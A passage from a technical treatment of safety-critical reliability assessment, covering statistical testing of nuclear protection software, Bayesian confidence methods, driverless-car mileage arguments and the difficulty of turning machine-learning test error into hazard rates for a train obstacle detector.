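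The tests must also be independent. If testers build 46,000 tests by replaying 460 scenarios a hundred times each, with small changes that never affect the outcome, they have effectively run only 460 tests. At 99% confidence, these support a pfd of only 10^-2. ONR expects every test to start with the system in an identical state, so that one test cannot influence the next. It also advises designers to limit how much a program's output depends on earlier events, which makes this condition easier to meet.

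The system under test has to be the one that will go into service, in the same configuration. For a protection system with four redundant channels, testing a single channel is simpler, but the company has to justify applying the result to all four.

Finally, a person or program, called the test oracle, has to judge whether each response was correct. An oracle that randomly overlooked one failure in ten would do little harm, because 11% more tests would make up for it. But if the oracle's developers misread the specification in the same way as the system's developers, the oracle would miss every failure caused by that misreading, however many tests they ran.

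ONR notes that much of the effort in statistical testing goes into specifying the mix of demands and building the equipment that delivers them. It considers the method applicable only to systems that act on demand, so the hourly rows of the table describe operating experience better than laboratory tests. A system that runs continuously responds partly to its own past outputs, which makes it hard to divide its operation into separate tests with the same starting point.

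### The tests for the UK EPR

EDF and Areva, the companies behind the UK EPR reactor design, proposed far fewer tests than the rule requires for 10^-4. According to ONR's *Protection System Independent Confidence Building Measures*, they proposed 5,000 tests on the real protection equipment and possibly 50,000 more on a simulator as research. ONR still expected 50,000 tests and asked the companies to analyse how many they could reasonably carry out.

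At 99% confidence, 5,000 tests without a failure support a claim that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most about 9 × 10^-4, while 50,000 support a claim of 9 × 10^-5. After 5,000 tests without a failure, confidence in a pfd of 10^-4 or lower would be only 39%.

ONR wanted the tests to use the final version of the software and to be ready to start once the equipment had passed its factory tests. It also wanted the companies to plan early enough that testing would not delay the plant's start-up. It argued that engineers already knew enough about the plant's possible transients (the rapid changes in temperature, pressure and other conditions that follow a fault) to estimate how long the tests would take.

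Fast, cheap computers have made very extensive simulated testing feasible, as Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe in their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, but simulation also introduces new doubts. What testers can claim then depends less on how many tests they run than on whether the test equipment and the oracle are trustworthy. If an assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that the simulator hides a serious failure, another million simulated tests will not remove that doubt.

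The same retrospective gives the required pfd for the UK EPR's protection as 10^-9, a hundred times stricter than the 10^-7 for Sizewell B. Under the zero-failure rule, showing this by testing alone would take 4.6 billion tests. ONR's 50,000 tests would support a pfd of 10^-4. The remaining factor of 100,000 would have to come from diverse systems and the argument that they do not fail together.

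### Why the strictest targets are out of reach

In 1993, two papers made the general case that nobody could demonstrate such figures for complex software before it entered service. One was *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, NASA researchers concerned with systems such as flight controls. They considered a program that reads its inputs ten times a second and must have a probability of failure of at most 10^-9 during a ten-hour flight. The program processes 360,000 inputs in that time, so its probability of failure per input must be below 2.8 × 10^-15.

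A program that just meets this target would run for an average of 10^10 hours, or about 1.1 million years, before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, but one failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the rate. Supporting the claim at 95% confidence would take about 3 × 10^10 hours of operation without a failure.

Developers had hoped to reduce the testing with reliability growth models. These models predict the reliability of a program's latest version from the times between failures as developers find and fix faults. Butler and Finelli applied one to data from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. In one program, the probability of failure per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first repair to about 0.0008 after the sixth. They extended this trend and found that the developers would have to remove 23 faults to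 reach the target. The 23rd would take about 340,000 years to cause a failure. Across the experiment's six programs, the equivalent time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini explained that reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, and removing the rarer ones that remain helps less. In their data from a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose 3.7-fold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total test time rose almost twelvefold. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

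Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run much faster than real time. If an input arrives once a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the average wait for a failure at their target falls to 1.3 years. They thought this exception had little relevance to flight controls, which read their inputs at least ten times a second. But the protection function in the running example fits it well, provided testers can simulate each demand quickly and judge the response correctly.

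The two papers also considered other evidence, such as redundant programs. Littlewood and Strigini looked at good development practice and combinations of evidence too. They concluded that combining sources can support a stronger claim than any single source, but that the claim often still falls several powers of ten short. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating SIL 4 software, while recognising that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

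Some engineers conclude from this argument that assigning probabilities to design faults wastes effort and encourages self-deception, and they would concentrate on better development methods. Others conclude that aviation authorities are right to certify software by its development process, since nobody can demonstrate 10^-9. In their retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini reply to both groups that choosing between development methods requires a view on which one makes accidents less likely, which is already a judgement about probability. If the evidence supports only modest confidence, they would rather say so. A society could then decline to use the system, use it with limited confidence, or openly accept a less strict target for its first years.

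They also reject the common reading that their work set a fixed limit of 10^-4 or 10^-5 for all software, because the limit depends on the system. A target can be meaningful and reasonable even if it is impossible to demonstrate that a system meets it. For example, at a rate of 10^-9 per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of a single such failure over 30 years.

A large fleet can eventually provide evidence that no test laboratory can. If 5,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year, they accumulate 15 million flight hours annually. Two years without a failure could support a claimed failure rate of 10^-7 per hour at 95% confidence, but supporting 10^-9 would take 200 failure-free years. In both cases, passengers would be flying on the aircraft before there was enough evidence to support the claim.

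### Adding what the assessor already believes

The 99% in the zero-failure rule is the confidence level defined earlier, not the probability that the system meets its target. An assessor can calculate that probability with Bayes' theorem, but needs a prior, a description of how likely each possible pfd was before the tests. Few assessors could justify a complete prior. An assessor may have good reason to think that a pfd is probably below 10^-5, but no basis for dividing the remaining probability among higher values such as 10^-4 and 10^-3.

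Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, needs only one probability from the assessor in its basic form. This is θ, the probability that the pfd is no worse than some goal ε, which is stricter than the required bound b. The method then finds the lowest confidence in the bound that any prior consistent with θ would give after the tests.

The worst prior can be found by reasoning about each part in turn. The assessor's statement puts a probability of θ somewhere between zero and ε. The least favourable place for it is exactly at ε, because a system there is the most likely of these to fail a test, so a run of successes supports it least. The remaining 1 − θ could lie anywhere above ε. Putting any of it between ε and b would help the claim, and putting it far above b would let the tests rule it out quickly. The least favourable place is therefore just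 above b, where the system violates the bound but has the best chance of passing. After n successes, the confidence is:

θ(1 − ε)^n ÷ [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives the example of an assessor who is 75% sure that a system's pfd is no worse than 10^-5 and wants to establish that it is no worse than 10^-4. With these values, the formula gives 88% confidence after 10,000 successful tests and 99% after about 39,000. The zero-failure rule needs 46,000 tests to reach its own 99% confidence level, so the saving is modest. The main gain is that the assessor can state a probability that the system meets its target.

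This gain depends on the assessor starting 75% sure of the goal. An assessor who starts only 25% sure of the same goal needs about 63,000 tests to reach 99%. If the assessor cannot put any prior probability on the goal, confidence stays at zero however long the testing lasts, because the worst-case prior then puts all its probability on failure rates just above the bound.

Evidence for θ can come from analysis of the program, the quality of its development and the record of similar systems, but such evidence gives only weak support for any particular number. In their retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini call it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still did not agree on what reliability they could claim for a system on the grounds that its developers had followed the methods for a particular SIL. The method makes this judgement explicit and handles it cautiously, but two competent assessors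 could still choose different values of θ.

### When one test predicts the next

All these calculations assume independent tests. Salako and Zhao examine what happens when an assessor doubts this, using a model with two parameters, the pfd and the probability that a failure follows a failure. If the two are equal, the tests are independent. If the second is higher, failures cluster, and so do successes.

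In the extreme case, the first result determines all the others. A system with a pfd just worse than 10^-4 would then have a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests. This could happen if the oracle never recognised the relevant failures, or if the test-generation method never produced a difficult demand. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, point out that more tests cannot help in this case.

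Even a small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken the failure-rate claim they support. In one example in *Demonstrating Software Reliability*, a system passes 100,000 tests. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the method supports a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 4.7 × 10^-5 with 99% confidence. If the assessor assigns a prior probability of just 0.35% to positive correlation between the tests, the best pfd the method can support with the same confidence is 0.1, about 2,000 times worse.

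For example, with the same 0.35% doubt, the earlier assessor, who started 75% sure of 10^-5, would see the worst-case confidence that the pfd is below 10^-4 change as follows.

| Successful tests | Confidence if tests are certainly independent | Confidence with 0.35% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 65,000 | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| 300,000 | over 99.99% | 91% |
| 500,000 | over 99.99% | 59% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | 1% |

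Counterintuitively, a million successes leave the assessor less confident than none, because the worst prior places the good system exactly at 10^-5, where it would fail about ten times in a million tests. That system is therefore very unlikely to produce a million successes in a row, and correlated tests become the better explanation. Most people would instead conclude that the pfd was much lower than 10^-5. The assessor's original statement is consistent with that conclusion, but the assessor gave it no probability that the method can rely on.

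The last row is therefore better read as a warning about missing evidence than as a prediction of what a sensible assessor would believe. The remedy is to examine the oracle and the choice of tests before running more tests. Salako and Zhao also show that confidence no longer collapses if the assessor can give a definite probability that the system has no faults. With a 70% probability of no faults and the same 0.35% doubt, confidence rises towards 99.5% and stays there. This assumption suits a simple reactor trip, and it fits Littlewood and Strigini's view that good development practice is evidence for the absence of faults more than for any particular failure rate.

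A few failures among the successes can also help, because perfectly correlated tests would all have failed or all have succeeded. After such a mix of results, a long run of further successes can again raise confidence towards certainty if the assessor's initial belief in correlation was weak enough. But each failure makes the required run much longer, and consecutive failures lengthen it further.

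### How far must a driverless car drive?

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock asked how many miles of driving would demonstrate that an autonomous vehicle is reliable. According to Salako and Zhao, Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If each mile counts as a test, the zero-failure rule requires 3.0 ÷ (1.09 × 10^-8), or about 275 million, miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that a vehicle's death rate is no higher than that. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

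A large fleet can cover that distance much faster, but it is less likely to do so without a death, even if other drivers cause most of its fatal crashes. The table gives the highest death rate per 100 million miles consistent with the record at 95% confidence, assuming each death occurs in a separate crash.

| Driverless miles | No deaths | Two deaths | Five deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.0 | 6.3 | 10.5 |
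| 300 million | 1.0 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| 600 million | 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.75 |
| 1 billion | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.05 |

Only entries below 1.09 support the claim that the fleet kills no more often than human drivers did in 2013. A company with 100 million miles and no deaths cannot make that claim, because a fleet almost three times as deadly as human drivers would still have a 5% chance of such a record. The record does not suggest that the fleet is dangerous either. Human drivers would be expected to cause only about one death over the same distance, which is too few to decide the question.

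Small improvements are even harder to establish. A fleet whose true death rate was 20% below the human rate would typically have to drive more than 6 billion miles, with about 56 deaths, before the 95% bound on its rate fell below the human rate.

Injuries are more frequent than deaths, so a fleet can support claims about them much sooner. Suppose human drivers on the same streets have 20 serious-injury crashes per 100 million miles, and a driverless fleet has five over that distance. The 95% upper bound on the fleet's rate is then 10.5, about half the human rate. The company could claim fewer serious injuries but would have no statistical basis for a claim about deaths. To infer fewer deaths from fewer injuries, it would also have to assume that the cars avoid the most severe crashes at least as well as they avoid the others. That assumption would be false for a car that was excellent at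 avoiding collisions at junctions but occasionally failed to see a pedestrian at high speed.

The human rate has to come from comparable driving. The figure of 1.09 covers all American roads, but a taxi service might avoid motorways, rural roads or snow. If the human fatality rate on the streets it uses is half that figure, the service needs twice as many miles to show that it is no worse than human drivers.

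Software updates also limit how far each version is driven. If a company runs 1,000 cars for 50,000 miles a year each and replaces the software every two months, each version drives about 8 million miles. Even with no deaths, those miles rule out only death rates above about 36 per 100 million miles, or 33 times the human rate. The company can combine the miles from all versions only if it can argue that each was at least as safe as the one before. Researchers have extended conservative Bayesian inference to such arguments, but the assessor has to supply the evidence that the new version is no worse.

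Prior belief can reduce the required mileage, as it reduced the number of tests. Salako and Zhao set the required bound for a car at 10^-8 fatal events per mile, close to the human rate, and the engineering goal at 10^-10. If an assessor started out 75% sure that the car met the goal, about 190 million miles without a death would give 95% confidence in the bound, compared with 300 million under the zero-failure rule. But the assessor would need that initial 75% confidence in a car being about a hundred times safer than a human driver.

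Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the EU's indicative criterion of 10^-7 deaths per hour requires 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at an average of 25 miles per hour. The proposed criterion of no fleet incidents, at 5 × 10^-12 per hour, would require 6 × 10^11 hours. The million cars in that example would drive only 10^10 hours in their ten years of service, less than 2% of that total.

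## Why a model's error rate is not a hazard rate

The test error of a train's obstacle detector is a rate per image, whereas a safety target is a rate per hour or per demand. To convert one into the other, an engineer has to know how often the train meets an obstacle, how many images the camera takes each time, and whether the model's mistakes repeat from one image to the next.

### From images to hours

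If a driverless freight train meets an obstacle once in 1,000 hours, its detector can miss at most one in 10,000 of these encounters and still meet the target of 10^-7 false "no obstacle" reports per hour. Suppose the camera takes five images during each encounter, the train brakes if the model finds the obstacle in any of them, and the model misses the obstacle in 1% of images.

If the errors are independent, a model with a 1% test error misses all five images with probability 0.01^5 = 10^-10, which is a million times lower than the target. If the model always repeats its mistake on the other four images, the probability is 10^-2, which is a hundred times higher than the target, even though the test error is still 1%.

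Real detectors fall between these extremes, and the beta factor used for redundant channels shows how close to independent this detector's misses would have to be. If a share β of the missed images have a cause that lasts for the whole encounter, the model misses at least β × 0.01 of encounters. To keep this at or below 10^-4, β must be at most 1%. A share that small is unlikely, because fog, darkness, a dirty lens and an unfamiliar object all last for the whole encounter. Taking 300 images instead of five would not lower this minimum, because the lasting causes would affect all of them.

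*Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions*, by Si, Krini and colleagues, illustrates how easily a calculation can assume independence. It calculates that a pedestrian detector's score would rise from 90.2% to 97.3% if any pedestrian found in at least two of three images were accepted. This is correct if the three images are independent, as the paper specifies. However, at the 65.8 images per second quoted for the detector with smaller images, the third image comes 0.03 seconds after the first. A car travelling at 50 km/h moves about 42 centimetres in that time, so the three images are nearly identical. The score is also an average precision, which combines missed pedestrians with false detections over a range of settings, and is not the chance of finding a pedestrian.

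A voting rule also has to limit false alarms. At ten images per second, a camera takes 36,000 images an hour. If the model wrongly reported an obstacle in one image in 10,000, and the train braked each time, it would brake unnecessarily about 3.6 times an hour. Requiring several positive images before braking reduces these stops but increases the chance of missing a real obstacle.

Demonstrating a miss rate no higher than 10^-4 with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 independent encounters without a miss. At one encounter per 1,000 hours, this requires 4.6 × 10^7 hours of running, or 92 years for a fleet of 100 trains that each run 5,000 hours a year. A test set of 230,000 images could cover 46,000 encounters, but if the images came from 500 encounters filmed at length, a perfect result would show with the same confidence only that the miss rate is below about 0.9% per encounter.

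### Comparing accuracy with SIL rates

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues write that the accuracy typically targeted for AI models, 80–99%, falls short of the tolerable hazard rates for SILs. They compare a percentage of inputs with a rate per hour and give no conversion. The table below gives one for the train example, assuming that every error is a missed obstacle.

| Accuracy per image | Hazards per hour if errors are independent | Hazards per hour if errors always repeat |
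|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.2 × 10^-7 | 2 × 10^-4 |
| 99% | 10^-13 | 10^-5 |
| 99.99% | 10^-23 | 10^-7 |

A model with 99% accuracy could therefore have a hazard rate of 10^-13, far better than SIL 4 requires, or one just too high for SIL 1. The 10^-13 figure is not credible, but accuracy alone cannot rule it out.

Accuracy also counts all errors equally. If one test image in a hundred contains an obstacle, a model that always reports "clear" is 99% accurate but misses every obstacle. Another model with the same accuracy might raise only false alarms and never cause the hazard. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction for traffic lights in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. Reading red as green is dangerous, but reading green as red only delays the vehicle.

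The comparison is therefore unfair as a calculation, but its conclusion is probably right for obstacle detection, because the conditions that make a model miss an obstacle tend to last. The Alstom team argues more convincingly that even high-performing models remain vulnerable to inputs unlike their training data. Their remark that an obstacle on the rails leaves "no room for errors" is too strong, because a tolerable hazard rate allows a very small number of errors.

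### Changes in the operational profile

*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) defines a network's generalisation error as the total probability, under the operational profile, of the inputs it gets wrong. If each input is a demand, this equals the probability of failure on demand (pfd). A test error estimates the pfd only if the test inputs follow the operational profile. For the train, a demand is a whole encounter rather than one image, so its error rate per image is not its pfd.

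A model's error rate depends on its operational profile, which can change even if the model does not. Suppose a detector misses one encounter in 100,000 in clear weather and one in 1,000 in fog, and the target is one in 10,000 overall. On an inland line where 1% of encounters happen in fog, it misses about 2 × 10^-5 of all encounters, a fifth of the target rate. On a coastal line where 20% happen in fog, it misses about 2.1 × 10^-4, about twice the target rate.

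Developers often don't try to match the operational profile. They normally collect balanced data, Dong and colleagues note, so that the model performs well on every category of input. A test set with equal numbers of clear and foggy encounters would give this detector a miss rate of 5 × 10^-4, about 25 times its real rate on the inland line. An engineer can correct this by weighting the result for each condition by how often that condition occurs in service. Dong and colleagues point out that estimating the profile does not require labelled images, so ordinary recordings from the train would do.

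This correction works only for conditions that the engineer has identified and tested. For a new line, the engineer also has to estimate the weights before the trains run. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical argument assumes a fixed system in an unchanging environment, and they call changes in the profile a major challenge for any argument from field experience.

An operational design domain partly solves this problem by specifying the conditions in which a system is meant to work. In an example from Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, experts limited the image brightness for a model that inspects welds, and allowed the part to be rotated by up to 30 degrees either way and to be up to 5 millimetres out of position. Such limits exclude some dangerous inputs but do not determine how often the permitted ones occur. If the domain includes fog, the inland and coastal lines both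 comply, however often each has fog.

Engineers can also monitor the inputs for drift, meaning a significant change from the training data. According to Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, many methods exist for detecting drift, but responding to it is harder because retraining and revising the domain are slow and expensive. Some changes would also be hard to detect. Cameras would record an increase in fog within days, but a new kind of obstacle might not appear for thousands of hours, and images of empty track would not reveal it beforehand.

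### Rare cases and biased collections

Unusual obstacles can together cause many misses even if each kind is extremely rare. Suppose there are a thousand kinds, each making up one encounter in a million, and the model misses all of them. Together they account for 10^-3 of encounters, ten times the permitted miss rate. A random sample of 46,000 encounters would contain about 46 of them, so the model would clearly fail the test. But if the developers then taught it to recognise every kind in the sample, about 955 kinds would remain, and the miss rate would fall only to about 9.5 × 10^-4.

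A test set that people assembled by searching for pictures of obstacles might contain none of these cases, because nobody thought to look for them. Goldman and Tsotsos argue that most image datasets have this weakness, and that collecting more images does not remove it. Their argument uses a formula for the expected squared error of a measured accuracy:

expected squared error = ρ² × (N − 1) ÷ n × (1 − n ÷ N) × σ²

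Here N is the number of possible images, n is the number collected, and σ² is the variance of the model's accuracy from image to image. ρ² is the average squared correlation between whether an image was collected and whether the model gets it right. For a random sample, ρ² is about 1/N, so the error shrinks as n grows. For other samples, nobody can calculate ρ from the collected images, and the worst case does not improve with n. In one of their illustrations, where ρ is 0.1, collecting half of all possible images gives a result only as accurate as a random sample of 100.

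Goldman and Tsotsos draw too strong a conclusion from this illustration when they say that, with 10^20 possible images, a test would need 5 × 10^19 of them to measure accuracy within 5 percentage points. This assumes that ρ stays at 0.1 for smaller collections, but under their own bound, ρ² can be at most about 10^-11 for a billion images. Their main point still holds, because selecting more images in the same way does not remove an error caused by the selection.

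There is also evidence that selection matters in practice. Image classifiers performed much worse on new test sets that researchers assembled by the same process as the originals. In one survey, a non-random sample of 250,000 people was only as informative as a random sample of ten. Weighting the images by category does not remove selection bias inside a category. If all the foggy test images show thin morning fog, giving them the correct total weight will not show how the model performs in thick fog.

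Random samples are possible in some domains. Goldman and Tsotsos give the example of testing a model on every X-ray taken at one hospital in a year, which is valid for that hospital if its X-rays change little from year to year. A railway could similarly record all the footage from its trains' cameras. The footage would be a good sample of ordinary running and so give a good estimate of false alarms, but the 100 trains in the earlier example would record only about 500 obstacles a year.

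Goldman and Tsotsos recommend examining how a model reaches its decisions instead of relying on accuracy. This might reveal that a model recognises ships by the water around them, but it would not produce a failure rate to compare with a target.

### Labels that are less reliable than the model

For a learned model, the test oracle is usually a person who labels each image. If people label 46,000 encounters and mislabel one in a thousand, they will produce about 46 wrong labels, whereas a detector exactly at the target would miss only 4.6 encounters on average.

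Testers can easily correct some labelling mistakes. If somebody labels a shadow as an obstacle and the model outputs "clear", the disagreement looks like a model failure, and a second person can check it. But if the labeller and the model both overlook a dark object on dark ballast, the label and the output match, so nobody checks. If labellers overlook half of the obstacles that the model misses, the real miss rate is twice the measured one.

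Placing objects on a test track solves this problem, because the testers know what is there without looking at the images. But the testers also choose the obstacles and their positions, so the encounters are no longer a random sample of those that occur in service.

Some images are ambiguous however carefully people label them. Zhao and colleagues divide generalisation error into three parts. Estimation error is how far the trained network falls short of the best network with the same architecture, and approximation error is how far that network falls short of the best possible classifier. The rest is Bayes error, which no classifier can avoid because the input does not determine the answer. If one encounter in a thousand produces images in which a crouching person looks exactly like a bush, neither better training nor a larger network will let a model tell them apart from those images. A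 thermal camera might, if the person and the bush differ in temperature.

### Evidence that retraining invalidates

Developers retrain models to correct mistakes or adapt them to new conditions. In a conventional program, an engineer can sometimes show that a correction affects only one part. Retraining can change any of a network's parameters, so retraining that improves its performance in fog could worsen it at night. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, therefore conclude that developers must revalidate the whole system after any retraining. Their conclusion is an engineering judgement, not an experimental result. If each new version needed 4.6 × 10^7 hours of new running, the fleet of 100 trains could validate about one version a century.

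Retraining an obstacle detector invalidates its old test results, but developers can test the new version on the old recordings if the camera and the operational profile have not changed. This works because what the camera sees before the train brakes hardly depends on the detector.

The recordings become weaker evidence each time developers learn from them. If a model misses five encounters out of 46,000 and the developers retrain it on those five, its detecting them afterwards is no longer evidence that it will detect similar obstacles. Using the recordings to choose between versions also weakens the evidence, even if nobody trains on them. A model with a miss rate of 10^-4 has a 1% chance of passing all 46,000 encounters. If developers try 100 such versions whose misses are unrelated, there is a 63% chance that at least one will pass. A company therefore has to set some encounters aside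 for a final test and replace them once it has used them.

### Confidence scores and generalisation bounds

Many networks give a score with each answer, such as 0.9999 for "clear". Si and colleagues argue, without offering measurements, that this score describes how well an input fits the function the network has learned, not how likely the answer is to be right. If so, a score of 0.9999 does not mean a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, and it cannot replace a long test.

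Many classifiers produce scores that add up to 1 across all their labels, whatever the input. A network whose only labels are "clear", "person" and "vehicle" has to divide that total among these three when given an image of a fallen tree, and most of it could go to "clear".

Developers can adjust the scores so that, for example, 99% of the answers with a score of 0.99 are correct on a set of labelled images. The scores are then useful for deciding when to slow the train. But it again takes about 46,000 independent examples with a score of 0.9999, all answered correctly, to show that at most one in 10,000 answers with that score is wrong. The result also depends on the operational profile, so it might not hold on another line.

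Statistical learning theory offers another apparent shortcut. A generalisation bound limits how much worse a model can be on new data than on its training data. One simple version is:

true error ≤ training error + √((b × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) ÷ (2n))

Here b is the number of bits needed to describe the model, n is the number of independent training examples, and δ is the permitted chance that the bound is wrong. Dong and colleagues trained a small network with 203,530 parameters on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. At 32 bits per parameter, the bound allows the true error to exceed the training error by 6.1, or 610 percentage points. An error rate cannot exceed 100%, so the bound provides no information.

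A stronger version of the bound applies when a model makes no training errors, but showing an error rate of 10^-4 with it would still take about 45 billion independent images for this small network. Other bounds use more information about the network and can be much tighter, but they typically assume that the training data come from the same distribution as the data in service, so they do not solve the problems of shift or selection. A separate test set needs far fewer images. If a network of any size makes no errors on 10,000 independent test images, its error rate is at most about 4.6 × 10^-4 at 99% confidence.

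Zhao and colleagues suggest that generalisation bounds could supply the prior belief that conservative Bayesian inference requires. But a bound of 5%, or even 0.1%, gives an assessor no reason to believe that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below a goal such as 10^-5.

### A model that divides the inputs into cells

Dong and colleagues made a serious attempt to calculate a failure probability for a trained classifier. They wanted to use more information than a test error contains, in particular how often each kind of input occurs and how the classifier behaves on small variations of it. Their measure is the probability of misclassification per random input. They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells and calculate:

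probability of misclassification = sum over all cells of (chance that an input falls in the cell × chance that the classifier gets it wrong there)

The first example is a challenge set by the train manufacturer Siemens Mobility. Each input is a point in a square, and the classifier must assign it to one of two classes. The method has four steps.

1. Measure the smallest distance between collected points of different classes, which was 0.004013, and choose slightly smaller cells. Cells with sides of 0.004 gave a grid of 250 by 250. Each cell should then contain points of only one class.
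2. Estimate the operational profile by replacing each collected point with a smooth bump and adding the bumps together.
3. Find each cell's correct class and run the classifier on random points inside the cell to see how often it is wrong.
4. Multiply the two estimates for each cell and add the results.

The estimated probability of misclassification was 0.0049, compared with a test error of 0.018. The estimate would have been 0.0030 if every cell had been given equal weight. The operational profile raised it because inputs were most common near the boundary between the classes, where the classifier made most of its mistakes.

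Dong and colleagues give 0.004899 as the upper bound at 97.5% confidence, barely above the estimate. Their formula gives this bound only if the values they list as variances are really standard deviations. If the values are variances, as labelled, the bound should be about 0.0088.

The method can also miss errors in cells without collected data. To find the correct class for such a cell, it runs the classifier on random points in the cell and accepts the majority answer. If the classifier is wrong throughout the cell, the method records no errors there. The researchers acknowledge that treating the majority answer as correct is a strong assumption when a classifier has regions of very poor performance. An unfamiliar kind of obstacle could create such a region.

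| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Inputs with different correct labels are a minimum distance apart, and the collected data reveal that distance | A new input may lie closer to the boundary than any collected so far |
| All inputs in a cell smaller than that distance have the same label | The estimated distance may be too large |
| The collected data follow the operational profile | Developers often collect balanced data |
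| The classifier does better than random guessing in every cell | It may be wrong throughout a cell |
| Inputs spread evenly within each cell | Real variations, such as changes in lighting, follow patterns |
| The estimates for all the cells are independent | Neighbouring cells share the same data and classifier |
| For images, the choice of cells to test is the main source of uncertainty | The estimated profile may be less certain |

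### Scaling the cell model to images

The input space for images is too large to divide into a grid. A handwritten digit in the standard dataset has 784 pixels, and dividing the range of each pixel in two would create about 10^236 cells. Dong and colleagues therefore trained another network to compress each image, into eight numbers for digits and 16 for small colour photographs, and estimated the operational profile from those numbers. They then tested only regions around known images.

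Researchers compared ordinary training with adversarial training, in which developers train the network on images they have altered to provoke mistakes.

| Network | Test error | Estimated probability of misclassification |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary training | 2.4% | 0.047% |
| Digits, adversarial training | 2.1% | 0.018% |
| Photographs, ordinary training | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| Photographs, adversarial training | 16.3% | 9.7% |

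For the photographs, adversarial training nearly doubled the test error but cut the estimated probability of misclassification by more than two-thirds. The estimate accounts for random changes to the pixels, which the test set does not include, so which network is better depends on how much of this variation occurs in service.

How the method selects regions may also make its estimates for images too low. It picks images at random from the collected data, where common kinds of image already appear more often, and then weights each one by its estimated frequency. If the data follow the operational profile, as the method assumes, this counts frequency twice. Suppose 90% of inputs fall in one region and 10% in another of the same size. The selection and the weights together would give the rare region a share of about 1.2% instead of 10%. If the classifier failed only there, the estimate would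 be about eight times too low.

Dong and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle that had to recognise six objects in a tank and a real ground vehicle that had to recognise five traffic signs. Adversarial training lowered the average precision on test images from 0.92 to 0.85 for the underwater vehicle and from 0.99 to 0.80 for the ground vehicle. The estimated probability of misclassification fell for the underwater vehicle, but they warn that the larger loss of precision on the ground vehicle could make it less reliable. They assessed only whether the models classified objects correctly, not whether the models located objects, tracked them or found them in time, and failing to notice an object in time is the main danger for an obstacle detector.

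### Rare-event simulation

Errors can be so rare within a region that random sampling would hardly ever find one. If the probability of an error is 10^-6, a tester would have to run the model a million times to expect one. For the image networks, Dong and colleagues used a faster method called adaptive multilevel splitting. It scores each sample by how close the model is to giving a wrong answer, keeps the closest tenth, creates new variations of those, and repeats. Six rounds are enough to reach an event with a probability of 10^-6, which takes about 6,000 runs with 1,000 samples per round.

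The method still takes time for large networks. At the reported speeds, assessing the 70,000 regions for the digits one after another would take about eight hours, and assessing 25,000 regions for the photographs would take almost two days. These times are manageable, and faster computers will reduce them.

Interpreting the result is a bigger problem. Around one digit, the estimated probability of an error was 5.85 × 10^-19, yet the estimate for the same network over all regions was 4.74 × 10^-4. A few much worse regions can determine the total, so an extremely small value for one region is little evidence about the whole network. That value also depends on the assumption that every small change to the pixels is equally likely, which no camera data could confirm to one part in 10^18. Similarly, a simulator that generates whole encounters can find rare combinations of the conditions its designers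 included, but it cannot estimate the risk from an obstacle they left out.

Even if the probability of misclassification were known exactly, it would still be a rate per image. The cells could help convert it to a rate per encounter, though Dong and colleagues do not use them this way. Suppose the five images in the train example all fall in one cell and vary independently within it. The chance of missing the encounter is then the fifth power of the cell's error probability, averaged over the operational profile. If every cell has an error probability of 1%, the result is 10^-10. If the model always fails in cells that contain 1% of encounters and never fails elsewhere, the result is 10^-2. To tell these cases apart, testers need to know how errors are distributed among cells, including cells for which they have no data.

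## Redundancy and monitoring around a learned component

A learned obstacle detector that misses 1% of encounters can be part of a system that misses one in 10,000, if other equipment catches 99% of the detector's misses. Engineers can add a simpler protection that overrides the model, add a monitor that stops the train when the model may be wrong, or have several different channels vote. They can also leave the model out of the safety calculation. The probability the supplier has to show depends on the design.

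| Design | Probability to be shown | Part it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Simple protection that can override the model | Its pfd, and how often the model makes it act | The protection, and the model as a source of demands |
| No credit for the model | A pfd that meets the target even if the model always fails | Everything except the model |
| Monitor that triggers a safe state | The chance that the model is wrong and the monitor stays silent | The model and monitor together |
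| Diverse channels with a vote | The chance that enough channels fail on the same demand to defeat the vote | All the channels together |

### Overriding the model or giving it no credit

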